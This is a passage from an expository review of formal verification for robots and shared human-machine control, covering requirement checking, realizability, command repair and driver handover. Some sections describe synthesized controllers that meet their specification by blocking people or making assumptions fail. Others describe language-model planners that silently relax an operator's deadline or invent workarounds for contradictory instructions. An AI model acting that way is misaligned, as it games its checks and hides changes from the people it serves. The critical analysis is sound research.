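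Of the 117 requirements, 44 call for an immediate response and 38 call for one thing to happen before another, together 70.1 percent of the total. In earlier FRET case studies, the most common timings were "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". The new pattern is plausible for a robot in physical contact with a person, but it comes from one robot, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not generalize from it. "Immediately" means only "in the same step of the model", so a proof about the model does not show how quickly a real arm stops.

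The requirements needed numbers in place of vague words. "Timely" became 5 ticks of the model's clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers reflect the expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments. FRET can show that a number is missing, but it cannot supply the right one. Stating the numbers does let people dispute them. For example, the accuracy requirement allows the robot to miss up to one potential collision in ten, which seems lax for a machine that pulls a sleeve over someone's arm.

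### Where the requirements conflict

FRET can also check realizability. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, describe this as checking whether an implementation exists that always meets the requirements, whatever inputs it receives from its environment. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the check separately for six categories of requirements. Within each category, FRET groups related requirements.

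| Category | Unique requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 42 | Four groups fail at the first moment; the checker crashed on one group and ran out of time on two |
| Communication and decision support | 35 | Failures at the first moment; one requirement conflicts with two others |
| Team capabilities and authority | 20 | Three failures at the first moment; several checks ran out of time |
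| Control and coordination | 10 | Several failures at the first moment |
| Information sharing and awareness | 9 | No problem found |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | No problem found |

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the failures at the first moment to missing assumptions about how the system starts, similar to leaving open whether a hospital robot starts in the laundry. They leave the repair to future work. They checked each category of requirements separately, so they would have missed a conflict between, say, a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

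The conflict they did find concerns spoken commands. One requirement is that the robot confirm a command immediately whenever there is ambiguity or risk. Two others require it to use several modes of communication before confirming, one when the spoken command is incomplete and the other when background noise is overpowering. Each requirement is sensible, and the three are satisfiable together because the robot can meet them all if their conditions never coincide. But a person who gives an ambiguous command in a noisy room triggers two of them at once. The robot must then confirm the command in the current step and also use several modes of communication first, so it can't meet both requirements. The counterstrategy is a single move that an ordinary patient could make by accident.

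Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing the first requirement so that, when there is ambiguity or risk, the robot must use several modes before it confirms the command. They repeated the check after this change but do not report the outcome. The new version also no longer requires the robot to confirm the command. In FRET's translation, "before" restricts the order of two events without requiring the second to happen, so a robot that never confirms a command would satisfy the new requirement.

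The check also ignores probabilities, because FRET does not yet support them in realizability checking. Ten of the 117 requirements contain probabilities, including the two about using several modes, which should hold with a probability above 0.9. The checker treated these requirements as if they had to hold every time. For collision detection, it may matter more that the formal requirement lists "collision detected" as a response by the robot. If the model lets the controller set this value freely, a controller can satisfy the requirement by reporting every collision, although a real robot can report only the collisions its sensors detect.

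### Guarantees that rest on generous assumptions

If an assumption fails, a specification of the form "assumptions imply guarantees" can hold even though the machine does nothing useful, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. An engineer who keeps adding assumptions until the checker reports success can therefore end up with a worthless proof. In the extreme case, an assumption that can never be true makes any command realizable. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, see a risk that engineers choose assumptions mainly to make a controller possible rather than to describe the environment faithfully.

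One example is a component that gives two devices access to a shared data bus on a chip. The original specification assumes that the bus is always active, so the guarantees lapse if somebody deactivates it for even one step. But a controller can provide all the same guarantees under the weaker assumption that the bus is active again and again. In the hospital example, the assumption G open (the door is always open) would likewise make the command realizable, but the robot's guarantee would lapse as soon as a nurse shut the door. Under GF open (the door is open again and again), the guarantee still holds after a nurse shuts the door.

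GR(1) still constrains the system when people break an assumption of the "again and again" type. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) explains that the system must keep its step-by-step rules at least as long as the environment keeps its own. If the staff stop opening the door, the robot no longer has to visit the ward, but it still must not drive into the shut door.

Sometimes the controller itself causes an assumption to fail. Ehlers and colleagues describe a specification which assumes that a door is open again and again, and that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. If the robot stops there and never moves, the two assumptions cannot both hold, so the robot satisfies its specification without carrying out its mission.

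Synthesis tools can produce controllers that satisfy their specification by blocking the other party. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells, where each has to visit two corners repeatedly. The synthesis tool slugs generated a controller for one robot on the assumption that the other keeps reaching its corners. That controller can wait for the other robot to pass, move into a corner the other robot needs, and stay there forever. This breaks the assumption, so the controller still counts as correct. It would also count as correct if the other party were a nurse, who would then be unable to work.

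Ehlers and colleagues point out that the loopholes can be numerous and hard to find, so adding exceptions to the assumptions does not solve the problem in general. Both papers instead change the game so that the environment must always have some way to fulfill its assumptions. This condition is about what remains possible, which linear temporal logic cannot express, so the algorithm has to enforce it directly. Majumdar and colleagues show that the worst-case running time grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. In practice, the new method can be much slower. Ehlers and colleagues needed almost eight minutes for the large maze instead of 28 seconds.

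The extra computation seems reasonable for a machine that shares a building with people, since it takes place before the robot starts work. But a cooperative controller only leaves the staff able to open the door; it doesn't ensure that they will. A ward that shuts its door every night and opens it every morning satisfies the assumption. If the ward closes for good, the robot will wait outside indefinitely without ever violating the specification.

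## What should the system do when a command cannot be met?

If a robot cannot deliver linen, the staff waiting for it need to know. When a check shows that a command is infeasible or unrealizable, the system can refuse and give a reason, ask the operator what they meant, propose a slightly different command, or acquire an ability that makes the original command possible. Which of these helps depends on why the command fails. For example, asking the operator to pick one of three cups doesn't help if the robot's arm cannot reach the table.

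### Finding the requirements that conflict

A specification can contain dozens of requirements, most of which may have nothing to do with the failure. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) searches for a minimal conflict set. No controller can satisfy all the requirements in such a set, but dropping any one of them makes the rest of the set satisfiable.

In their example, a robot starts at one end of a building and has to keep visiting a room at the other end. It must stay out of region 5, which lies on the only route, whenever it senses a person. It must also keep its camera on at all times. The command is unrealizable because the robot might sense a person at every step. An algorithm isolates the conflict by deleting the rules one at a time:

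1. Without the rule about people, the robot can reach the room. The rule is therefore part of the conflict, and the algorithm puts it back.
2. Without the rule about the camera, the robot still cannot be sure of reaching the room. The algorithm leaves this rule out for good.

The starting position, the rule about people and the goal remain, and the operator needs to hear about all three. An earlier method identified the right goal but highlighted every rule, including the one about the camera.

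This procedure needs a separate realizability check for each rule, which is slow for long specifications. Raman and Kress-Gazit also describe a faster method that examines only a fixed number of steps, but it can give a misleading answer. In the example, the robot needs more than eight steps to reach the room even if nobody is around, so with a limit of eight steps or fewer, the method reports the building's layout as the problem and omits the rule about people.

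A specification can have several minimal conflict sets. Suppose a command requires a drone to be at three distant places at noon. Any two of these requirements conflict, so there are three minimal sets, and the order of deletion determines which one the algorithm finds. If the operator drops one of the two reported places, the other still conflicts with the third, so the system has to repeat the search after every repair.

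In *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016) use an optimizer to find the conflict set for commands with distances and deadlines. They translate the formula and the vehicle's dynamics into linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. If no motion satisfies all the constraints, standard solvers can return an irreducible infeasible set, which is a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but can if any one is removed. The method traces these constraints back to parts of the formula. It can then suggest a repair that changes the formula's numbers, such as deadlines and limits, as little as possible.

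### Two repairs for one command

"As little as possible" requires a way to compare different kinds of changes. The drone in the earlier example has to fly 10 meters in 6 seconds but covers only 9 against the headwind. The wind and the drone's top speed are fixed, which leaves two simple repairs.

| Repair | New command | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow more time | 10 m within 6.67 s | 0.67 s | 11.1% |
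| Accept a nearer point | 9 m within 6 s | 1 m | 10% |

Allowing more time is the smaller change if the changes are measured in seconds and meters, but accepting a nearer point is smaller if they are measured in percent, or in seconds and kilometers. Somebody has to choose which measure the optimizer minimizes.

None of these measures accounts for what the drone is being used for. If the operator wants a photograph of a runner who will cross the finish line in 6 seconds, the drone can still take it from a meter short, but not if it arrives late. If the drone has to land on a charging pad, the operator would much rather wait two-thirds of a second than have it stop a meter short. The formula is the same in both cases, so no calculation on the formula alone can determine which repair the operator wants.

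The smallest change can also be dangerous. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, two cars approach an intersection at right angles, each starting from rest one meter from the center. One accelerates at 2 m/s². The other, which the controller drives, must accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². The cars must never both be within half a meter of the center at the same time, but under these conditions the controller cannot prevent this.

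The controlled car could let the other one pass if its minimum acceleration fell from 1.5 to about 0.67 m/s², a change of 0.83. The engineer could instead shrink the protected distance from 0.5 to 0.14 meters, a change of 0.36. An optimizer that compared the raw numbers would choose the second repair, which removes most of the protection. Ghosh and colleagues guard against unreasonable repairs by restricting the search to a set of permitted changes.

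### A language model picks what to relax

Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, use the operator's own words to choose between repairs. Their method for drones works as follows:

1. A small language model translates the instruction into a formula. On 4,000 test examples, its output matched the reference formula exactly 98.0 percent of the time.
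2. An optimizer looks for a path that satisfies the formula within the drone's limits on speed and acceleration.
3. If there is no such path, the solver returns an irreducible infeasible set, and the software traces it to particular conditions and times in the formula.
4. A language model receives the original instruction, the formula and the list of conflicting conditions. For each condition, it chooses whether to relax the place or the time. It cannot choose both, and it does not set the amount.
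5. The optimizer adds an adjustable allowance to each chosen item, with a penalty on its size, and computes how much relaxation the flight needs.
6. The software writes the new numbers into the formula and plans again, so the final path satisfies the repaired formula exactly.

Obstacles and no-fly zones never appear on the list in step 4, so the language model cannot relax them. Ping and colleagues argue that a formally minimal repair may weaken an essential part of the task when the deadline could have been relaxed instead. An instruction that mentions a runner or a charging pad contains a clue about what is essential, which the formula lacks.

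The evidence for the repair step is a single simulated mission. A drone with a top speed of 5 m/s had to reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle in its path forced a detour. The language model chose to relax the deadline, which moved to 30 seconds. The team also flew a real quadrotor, which searched three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding five no-fly zones, but that command needed no repair. Neither test shows how often the language model picks the repair an operator would have picked.

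The size of the relaxation also depends on the engineer's choices, because the optimizer weighs it against control effort and a margin for satisfying the formula. More importantly, the repaired formula goes straight back to the planner, so an operator who asked for 20 seconds gets 30 without a chance to object. That may be harmless if the deadline was a rough guess, but if the translation was wrong, the repair hides the mistake. Suppose the operator said "within two minutes" and the model translated this as 20 seconds. Relaxing the deadline to 30 seconds makes the mission flyable but leaves the error in place. A plain-language restatement before takeoff would probably have exposed it.

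### Giving the robot a new skill

Sometimes the command is reasonable, but the robot lacks a skill it needs. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common form of this problem, in which an assumption about the environment fails while the robot is working.

In one example, a factory robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table, depending on whether the cup is full. The controller relies on the assumption that the cup can fill or empty only while it stands on a table. An empty cup must not enter the area at the far end of the route. Halfway along the route, the cup unexpectedly empties. The robot's skill for this route leads into the forbidden area, and the robot has no skill for turning back. If it had one, it could return the cup to the loading table and wait for a refill.

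INPROVF uses a language model to invent such skills and a formal check to test them. The language model first describes the workspace and the existing controller in ordinary language. It then uses these descriptions, the task and the failed assumption to propose new skills. Each proposal lists the skill's starting conditions, intermediate states and result. A program checks the format, loosens the failed assumption to allow what has just happened, and tests whether the specification is realizable with the new skills.

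If the specification cannot be met, the synthesis tool produces a counterstrategy, a large graph that a language model may not be able to use. Two algorithms therefore extract short messages from it. The first finds dead ends, where the robot has no permitted move, and reports the skill and the rule involved. In the factory, for example, a proposed skill would have put the robot in the same place as a traffic cone. The second finds groups of states that the robot can never leave and lists the goals it cannot achieve there, such as returning an empty cup to the loading table. The language model then revises its proposal, for up to five rounds.

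Meng and colleagues tested 12 failed assumptions in four workspaces, with three runs each. The language model was OpenAI's o1-preview, which is more than two years old.

| Version | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 35 of 36 | 97.22% |
| Without feedback from the formal analysis | 26 of 36 | 72.22% |
| Without the plain-language descriptions | 20 of 36 | 55.56% |

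The team's earlier method, which uses only formal techniques, took an average of 144 seconds in the small factory, compared with 92 seconds for INPROVF. In the three larger workspaces, it did not finish within the 50-minute limit. When the team removed the limit for one case, it ran out of memory after more than five hours. Meng and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair, because the formal method ran as unoptimized code on ordinary processors. They also had no standard set of test cases.

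A poor proposal from the language model wastes time but does not pass the realizability check. However, passing this check shows only that the skill would solve the problem in the formal model. A feasibility analysis is still needed to determine whether the robot's wheels and arm can perform the new skill, since neither the realizability check nor the format check tests that.

### Do robots ask when they should?

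These methods start from a formal check that has found a problem. Many robots have no such check and rely on a language model to detect problems with an instruction. The benchmark by Yeke and colleagues showed that such models usually go ahead anyway, but how often they do so depends heavily on the kind of problem. Across six models, the average rate of abstention, which includes asking for clarification, was 41.3 percent when the requested object was missing but only 2.6 percent when several objects fitted the description.

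For contradictory instructions, such as handing over a block without touching it, the rates ranged from 5.4 to 36.3 percent. When GPT-5.4 failed to report a contradiction, it often carried out half of the instruction or invented a compromise, such as placing an object on "the table area of the tray". More reasoning did not help, as GPT-5.4 Mini abstained in 14.8 percent of all cases at a low reasoning setting and 9.8 percent at a high one. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the model may use the extra reasoning to construct workarounds. Some operators might welcome a few of these, such as pushing a cup with a cloth after an order not to touch it, but the benchmark counts them as failures.

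A formal check can catch contradictions but not ambiguity that was lost when the command was translated into a formula. If the operator says "move the wooden block" when there are three and the language model picks one, the resulting formula is precise and feasible, so the check finds nothing wrong. The system therefore has to ask which block the operator means before it writes the formula.

*ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a household planner that can do this. Language models interpret the instruction and search a database of the building, and a conventional planning program computes the robot's actions. In a test on ten ambiguous tasks, the system achieved the intended goal in eight when a person answered its questions, and in one when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions.

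Even a poor question could lead to a correct plan. In one task, the user wanted the robot to bring "the thing that broke while cooking yesterday". The system asked whether this was a kitchen drawer or a vegetable basket. The user replied that it was the oven, and the plan was then correct.

Ten further tasks were infeasible. The system asked for clarification on nine of them, for instance by pointing out that there were only three books when the user wanted five. In the tenth, the user asked it to turn on a book, and it planned to turn on a lamp. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 55 percent and almost 100 percent. The tasks were also easier than they would be in a real home, because the database listed everything in the building, while a robot that has not looked in every cupboard cannot be sure that an object is missing.

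A robot's refusal can therefore be mistaken, which is another reason to explain it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair with a robotic arm whose user can ask why it will not do something. A language model compares the question with the robot's records and explains whether the robot lacks information about the object, has not detected it, has not been trained for the action, or has records showing that a precondition is unmet. If the robot will not open a drawer because its records show the drawer as already open, the user can say that it is closed, and the system corrects the record. Teaching the robot a new kind of object or action usually requires an expert.

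### Who may relax a safety limit?

In another infeasible task from Nam and colleagues, the user asks the robot to bring a book to another floor but not to use the stairs, because the baby is on them. There is no other route. The system explained this and asked whether the user wanted it to use the stairs anyway.

The evaluation counts this reply as an appropriate request for clarification, and the reply does state the conflict clearly. But a careless "yes" would remove a limit that protects the baby. It would be better to ask whether the baby is still on the stairs, since the limit is no longer needed if the baby has left, and the book can wait otherwise.

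Ping and colleagues avoid the problem by never relaxing safety requirements, which works as long as somebody has labeled the requirements correctly. The right label is not always obvious from the formula. The deadline in "Leave the yard within 20 seconds" may express a preference for speed, or it may be there because a crane starts moving after that. A system that treats every deadline as negotiable could extend this one to 30 seconds and report a successful repair.

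Who can approve a change to a requirement should depend on whom the requirement protects. Operators can reasonably decide how long to wait for their own delivery. If a limit protects other people, whoever is responsible for their safety, such as a site's safety engineer, should decide, not the operator or a language model. That person also needs to see the consequence in concrete terms, for example that the protected distance would fall from 50 to 14 centimeters. A formula is not enough, given that participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment readily approved specifications that allowed their own side to lose.

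An approved change produces a new specification that the old proof does not cover, so the system has to repeat its checks before it acts. Approval also takes time, and a drone may already be in the air when the conflict appears. The drone needs a safe way to wait, such as hovering or landing, and the engineer has to verify this behavior too, including whether the battery will last until somebody answers.

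## How can a person and a machine share control without losing the guarantee?

A machine that cannot guarantee it will meet its specification can also prompt the operator to take over. A partly automated car, for example, steers and brakes by itself, but the driver has to take the wheel in situations the car cannot handle. A proof about the car alone covers the trip only up to that handover, which may be the most dangerous moment.

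Some researchers have tried to verify the handover of control between the person and the machine. Others let both share control all the time, either by mixing their commands or by correcting the person's commands when necessary.

### When should the car call the driver?

In 2014, Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, set out a method for specifications that no fully automatic controller can guarantee. Their system has three parts. An automatic controller drives the car, the driver can take over at any time by touching the wheel or a pedal, and an advisory controller alerts the driver when necessary. The system has to meet four criteria, which they derived from the US road safety agency's description of limited self-driving:

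- **Monitoring.** Each alert depends only on what has happened so far, not on predictions.
- **Minimally intervening.** Alerts keep a combined cost as low as possible. The cost reflects how likely a failure is and how much driving the person has to do.
- **Prescient.** The alert comes at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T represents the driver's response time.
- **Conditionally correct.** The automatic controller operates correctly until the alert and for another T − 1 steps after it.

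The algorithm takes a GR(1) specification and a value for T, and works as follows:

1. Test whether the specification is realizable. If it is, construct a fully automatic controller and stop.
2. If not, compute a counterstrategy, the moves by which the environment can force a failure. Draw it as a graph in which nodes are states and edges are steps.
3. Mark the nodes from which the environment can force a failure at once, and those in loops where it can keep the controller from its goal forever.
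4. Remove the marked nodes and all nodes that lead to one within T − 1 steps, because an alert there would come too late.
5. Give each edge a cost, and find the cheapest set of edges that cuts every path from the start toward failure.
6. Construct an automatic controller on the assumption that the environment never makes the moves on the cut edges. The advisory controller watches for these moves and alerts the driver as soon as one occurs.

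For an edge that does not lead straight to a marked node, the cost is:

penalty × steps to the nearest failure / number of moves open to the environment

The engineer chooses the penalty. An early alert has a higher penalty because the driver then has to drive for longer. An edge has a lower penalty if the environment has many other moves, because Li and colleagues assume for simplicity that the environment picks among its moves at random, which makes each one less likely.

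Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and the environment always has four moves. A move three steps from failure has a weight of 0.075, and a move two steps from failure has a weight of 0.05. If the early move can lead to three of the later ones, the algorithm issues one early alert, because 0.075 is less than the total of 0.15 for alerts at all three. If it can lead to only one, the algorithm issues the alert at the later move. "Minimally intervening" therefore means minimal for the chosen penalty, and a different penalty can change when the alert is issued.

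### A car that loses sight of the one ahead

In one example, an automated car, A, has to follow car B along a two-lane road. The road is divided into numbered squares, with even numbers in one lane and odd numbers in the other. Car A can see two squares ahead unless another car is in the way. In each step, A and a third car, C, can advance up to two squares, and B can advance one. No controller for A can guarantee keeping B in sight, because C may cut in between them.

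At the start, A is on square 4 with B just ahead on square 6, while C is behind them in the other lane, on square 1. With T = 1, the algorithm produces three moves to watch for:

| Car B's next square | Car C's next square |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 |

If the other cars make any of these moves, the driver gets an alert. The first move puts C in position to block A's view on the next step. If the other cars never break the assumption, the automatic controller is guaranteed to follow B without a collision.

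One step is also the longest warning this starting position allows. The theorem behind the algorithm requires every marked node to be at least T steps from the start, and C can get into position with its first move. With T = 2, the driver would need an alert before anything had moved.

### What a timely warning guarantees

The theorem guarantees that the driver has time to respond, but not that the driver will use it well. The model allows the driver to respond to traffic in any way, so the theorem also holds for a driver who swerves into car C. It also assumes that the driver takes over during or just after the T − 1 extra steps, so the proof does not cover what happens afterward if the driver is asleep.

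The driver has no advantage over the automatic controller in the model either. Both have the same information and possible actions, and the counterstrategy defeats every controller limited to these. Handing over can therefore help only if the driver has an advantage the model leaves out. For example, the driver may be able to see car B over the roof of car C, or may guess where B is going. An engineer who relies on a handover should be able to name that advantage.

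Li and colleagues also suggest a rule for giving control back. After the handover, the advisory controller keeps monitoring the road and alerts the driver when the car reaches a state from which the automatic controller can again guarantee the specification under the added assumption. They leave other arrangements to future work.

### How long does a driver need?

T is measured in steps, so the engineer has to convert a driver's response time into a number of steps. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, but more recent evidence shows a much wider range. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It cites a large analysis in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported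 from real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds.

These figures measure the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel slightly or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. At that point the driver has only begun to deal with the hazard.

The distributions are also skewed, with some drivers taking far longer than the average. No value of T covers every driver, so in practice the engineer has to pick one that most drivers can meet, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. The warning time needed to cover 99 percent of such drivers depends on the shape of the distribution.

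| Assumed distribution | Sufficient warning | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped (normal) | 6.5 s | about 220 m |
| Any shape with this mean and standard deviation | 16.0 s | about 530 m |

The second row follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean. The first row is probably too low because real takeover times are skewed. The second row is safe if the mean and standard deviation are accurate, but it would require the car to detect trouble half a kilometer ahead.

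Longer warnings also change how drivers behave. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds to respond when they had 3 seconds of warning and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Response time thus depends partly on the length of the warning, whereas the theorem treats it as a fixed number. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore the request.

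One proposal is to adapt the warning to the situation, with a time budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies compared for that proposal, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. An engineer who set T to the takeover time alone would leave out the buffer, which is the larger part of the time the driver needs.

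### Predicting whether the driver will respond

An adaptive budget requires a prediction for the current driver. *DeepTake* (2020) presents a neural network that uses a survey taken before the trip, vehicle data, physiological measurements and what the driver is doing instead of driving. It predicts whether the driver will respond to a takeover request (96 percent accuracy), how quickly (93 percent) and how well they will then drive (83 percent). If the errors were independent, all three predictions would be right about 74 percent of the time.

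Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, explain what formal verification can establish about such a network. The basic property is local robustness. Given one input x and a distance δ, a verification tool tries to prove that

network(x′) = network(x) for every x′ closer to x than δ

If the property is false, the tool returns a counterexample, which engineers can use to retrain the network. A similar check shows how much a single measurement can change before the prediction changes.

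Each proof covers only a small region around one input. To cover more, the analyst can group recorded inputs that have the same label and verify the region around the center of each group. A car could then rely more on predictions inside these regions than on those outside them.

The tool can also rule out a particular error, such as giving the label "slow" to any input near a fast driver's, which is the example Grese and Pasareanu use. The opposite error is more dangerous when choosing a time budget, because a slow driver labeled "fast" would get too little warning. The same kind of check can cover that error too. But a robustness proof doesn't show that a prediction is correct, since a network that labels every driver "fast" is perfectly robust.

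The Safe-SCAD research project uses a network called DeepTake to keep drivers attentive. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) argues that DeepTake is accurate enough, but only because the project is meant for cars whose lane-keeping system can ensure safety at all times. If necessary, such a car performs a minimum-risk maneuver by itself.

With this fallback, a wrong prediction may cause an unnecessary stop but should not cause a crash. The safety guarantee now depends on the maneuver being possible rather than on the driver, so the engineer has to verify that the car can complete it from every state in which the driver's time might run out. That may be hard to show for a car in the fast lane of a highway with no shoulder.

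### Mixing two sets of commands

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) shows how to guarantee the result when a machine mixes its own commands with the operator's. It considers a wheelchair user who wants to leave a room where a robotic vacuum cleaner is moving at random. The user's commands may cause a collision, while the machine's own route may be safe but very different from what the user wants.

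If the user's command is "up" and the machine's is "right", there is no command halfway between them. The method therefore mixes probabilities. In each state, the human strategy gives the probability that the user chooses each action, and the machine has a strategy of the same kind. The blended strategy is:

blended probability = b × human probability + (1 − b) × machine probability

The weight b is between 0 and 1 and can vary by state. For example, the human strategy might get a weight of only 0.1 near the vacuum cleaner.

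The algorithm first looks for a blended strategy that satisfies the specification with a required probability and stays as close as possible to the human strategy. It measures closeness by the largest change in the probability of any action in any state. It then uses the formula to calculate the machine's strategy.

Here is a small example. A wheelchair user takes the left door 60 percent of the time and the right door 40 percent. The chance of getting out safely is 50 percent through the left door and 90 percent through the right, so the overall chance is:

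0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

Suppose the specification requires 0.70. The smallest shift that achieves this moves ten percentage points from the left door to the right. The minimum deviation is therefore 0.1, and the blended strategy uses each door half of the time. If b is 0.5, the machine's own strategy has to be 40 percent left and 60 percent right.

In a model with thousands of states, the algorithm finds the smallest deviation by repeated halving. It first tests whether a deviation of 0.5 is enough, then tries 0.25 if it is or 0.75 if it is not. Each test is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Ten tests determine the answer to within 0.001.

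### Why a small correction can rescue a mission

Cubuktepe and colleagues also asked three people to control a simulated drone that had to keep visiting three regions in turn while avoiding restricted zones and two enemy aircraft. The model had 15,625 states. They estimated the human strategy by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions.

The human strategy violated the specification with a probability of 0.496. The blended strategy satisfied it with a probability of at least 0.7, as required, and changed the probability of any action by at most 0.038. The team's earlier method needed changes of up to 0.418 to meet the same requirement, but it took 481 seconds instead of 749.

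A change of less than four percentage points can make such a difference because small risks add up over many decisions, as the nurse's slips did. If each of 50 steps has a 1.4 percent risk of failure, the mission succeeds 49 percent of the time. Cutting the risk per step to 0.7 percent raises the success rate to 70 percent.

Still, a requirement of 0.7 allows three missions in ten to fail. Raising it to 0.9 increased the largest change to 0.093. A limit on the expected time to reach the next region could have a much greater effect.

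| Required probability of success | Time limit 80 | Time limit 40 | Time limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.126 | 0.380 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.163 | 0.598 |

With the strictest requirements, the blended strategy has little in common with the human one in some states.

The machine can often contradict the person even when the overall probabilities change little. In the example with the doors, suppose the wheelchair follows the user's choice half of the time and otherwise picks a door by the machine's strategy. It then goes through a door the user did not choose 26 percent of the time, although the overall probabilities differ by only ten percentage points. If b rises to 5/6 and the machine always picks the right door, this happens only 10 percent of the time. An engineer should therefore check how often the machine contradicts individual commands, especially since, as Cubuktepe and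 colleagues point out, people usually prefer to keep as much control as possible.

### When the operator adapts to the help

The guarantee for a blended strategy depends on the estimate of the human strategy. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that it takes 1,060 demonstrations to be 99 percent sure that the estimated probability of success is within 0.05 of the true one.

A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the method assumes the assistance does not change how people behave. Suppose the wheelchair user notices that the machine makes up for bad choices, becomes careless and starts taking the left door 80 percent of the time. With b = 0.5 and the same machine strategy, the wheelchair now goes left 60 percent of the time. The chance of getting out safely drops back to 0.66, even though the machine is working as designed. This is a realistic concern, because Kress-Gazit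 and colleagues observe that people take more risks around a familiar machine.

Cubuktepe and colleagues tested the drone method on altered human strategies, changing the probabilities by up to 0.5. With a requirement of 0.7, the necessary correction stayed between 0.032 and 0.037. But they computed a new solution for each altered strategy, and these solutions differed from the original by up to 0.506. The test shows that the method can accommodate different operators, but not that a solution for one operator remains valid when that operator changes.

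### Correcting only the commands that rule out success

Another approach does not need to predict the operator at all. Gao, Jiang and colleagues, in *Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications*, let a person steer a vehicle freely as long as at least one acceptable task remains possible. In their example, a remote operator parks a car in either a narrow space or a broad one and does not have to announce which. Every 0.2 seconds, the controller does the following:

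1. For each task, it computes the permitted inputs. These are the inputs after which the vehicle can still complete the task despite any disturbance within the stated bounds.
2. If the operator's input is permitted for at least one task, the vehicle carries it out unchanged.
3. If it is not permitted for any task, the controller replaces it with a permitted input.
4. The controller updates its estimate of which task the operator wants.

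To choose the replacement in step 3, the controller takes the nearest permitted input for each task, divides its distance from the operator's input by the task's estimated probability, and picks the input with the lowest result. Suppose the nearest permitted input for the narrow space is 0.2 away and the estimated probability is 20 percent, while for the broad space they are 0.4 and 80 percent. The results are 1.0 and 0.5, so the controller steers toward the broad space, even though this is the larger correction. A wrong estimate can therefore make the correction larger than necessary, but not unsafe.

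Gao and colleagues prove that if every task is possible at the start, at least one remains possible at every later step, whatever the operator does. The operator can therefore switch between tasks during the drive until one of them becomes impossible.

They tested this with a small robotic car. The operator sat at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals and watched the car's camera feed over a mobile network. The operator parked in the broad space without a collision, and the controller corrected some of the inputs. After 4.6 seconds the car could no longer reach the narrow space, so that task had no permitted inputs left. They describe only one drive, so the test shows that the method can run in real time, but not how well operators in general could use it.

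The proof does not guarantee that the car ever parks. An operator can stop in the middle of the lot and keep giving permitted inputs forever, just as the drone can hover forever in a state from which it could still reach its goal.

Some evidence suggests that people accept corrections of this kind. In a user study in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025), participants finished their tasks faster with such assistance, had no collisions and did not feel that they had lost control. The method also kept a real robotic arm safe despite disturbances. It assumes that the machine follows known linear equations that do not change over time, which many vehicles do only approximately.

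### Adding a requirement on the way

In the parking example, the designer lists all the tasks in advance, but sometimes a new requirement appears only during the trip. *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* (Gao, Abate and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general way to compute permitted inputs, and it can handle such changes. The method turns a formula into a tree of sets of states, connected by logical and temporal operators, and adds a branch when the formula gets a new part.

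In one simulation, a vehicle must travel along a 150-unit road. Its sensors reach 15 units ahead, and two broken-down vehicles, not known in advance, are in its lane. The original formula requires only that the vehicle stay on the road until it reaches the target. When the vehicle senses the first obstacle, the controller adds "always stay out of this area" to the formula and computes the inputs that the combined formula permits. The controller could add an operator's new instruction in the same way.

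As with a repaired command, the old proof does not cover the new formula. The updated tree starts with the intersection of two sets, the states from which the vehicle can reach the target and the states from which it can avoid the obstacle. If the obstacle blocked the whole road, a vehicle in front of it could be in both sets, because it could reach the target if the obstacle were not there and could avoid the obstacle by standing still. But it could not do both, just as the drone in the earlier example could not fly east and west before the same deadline.

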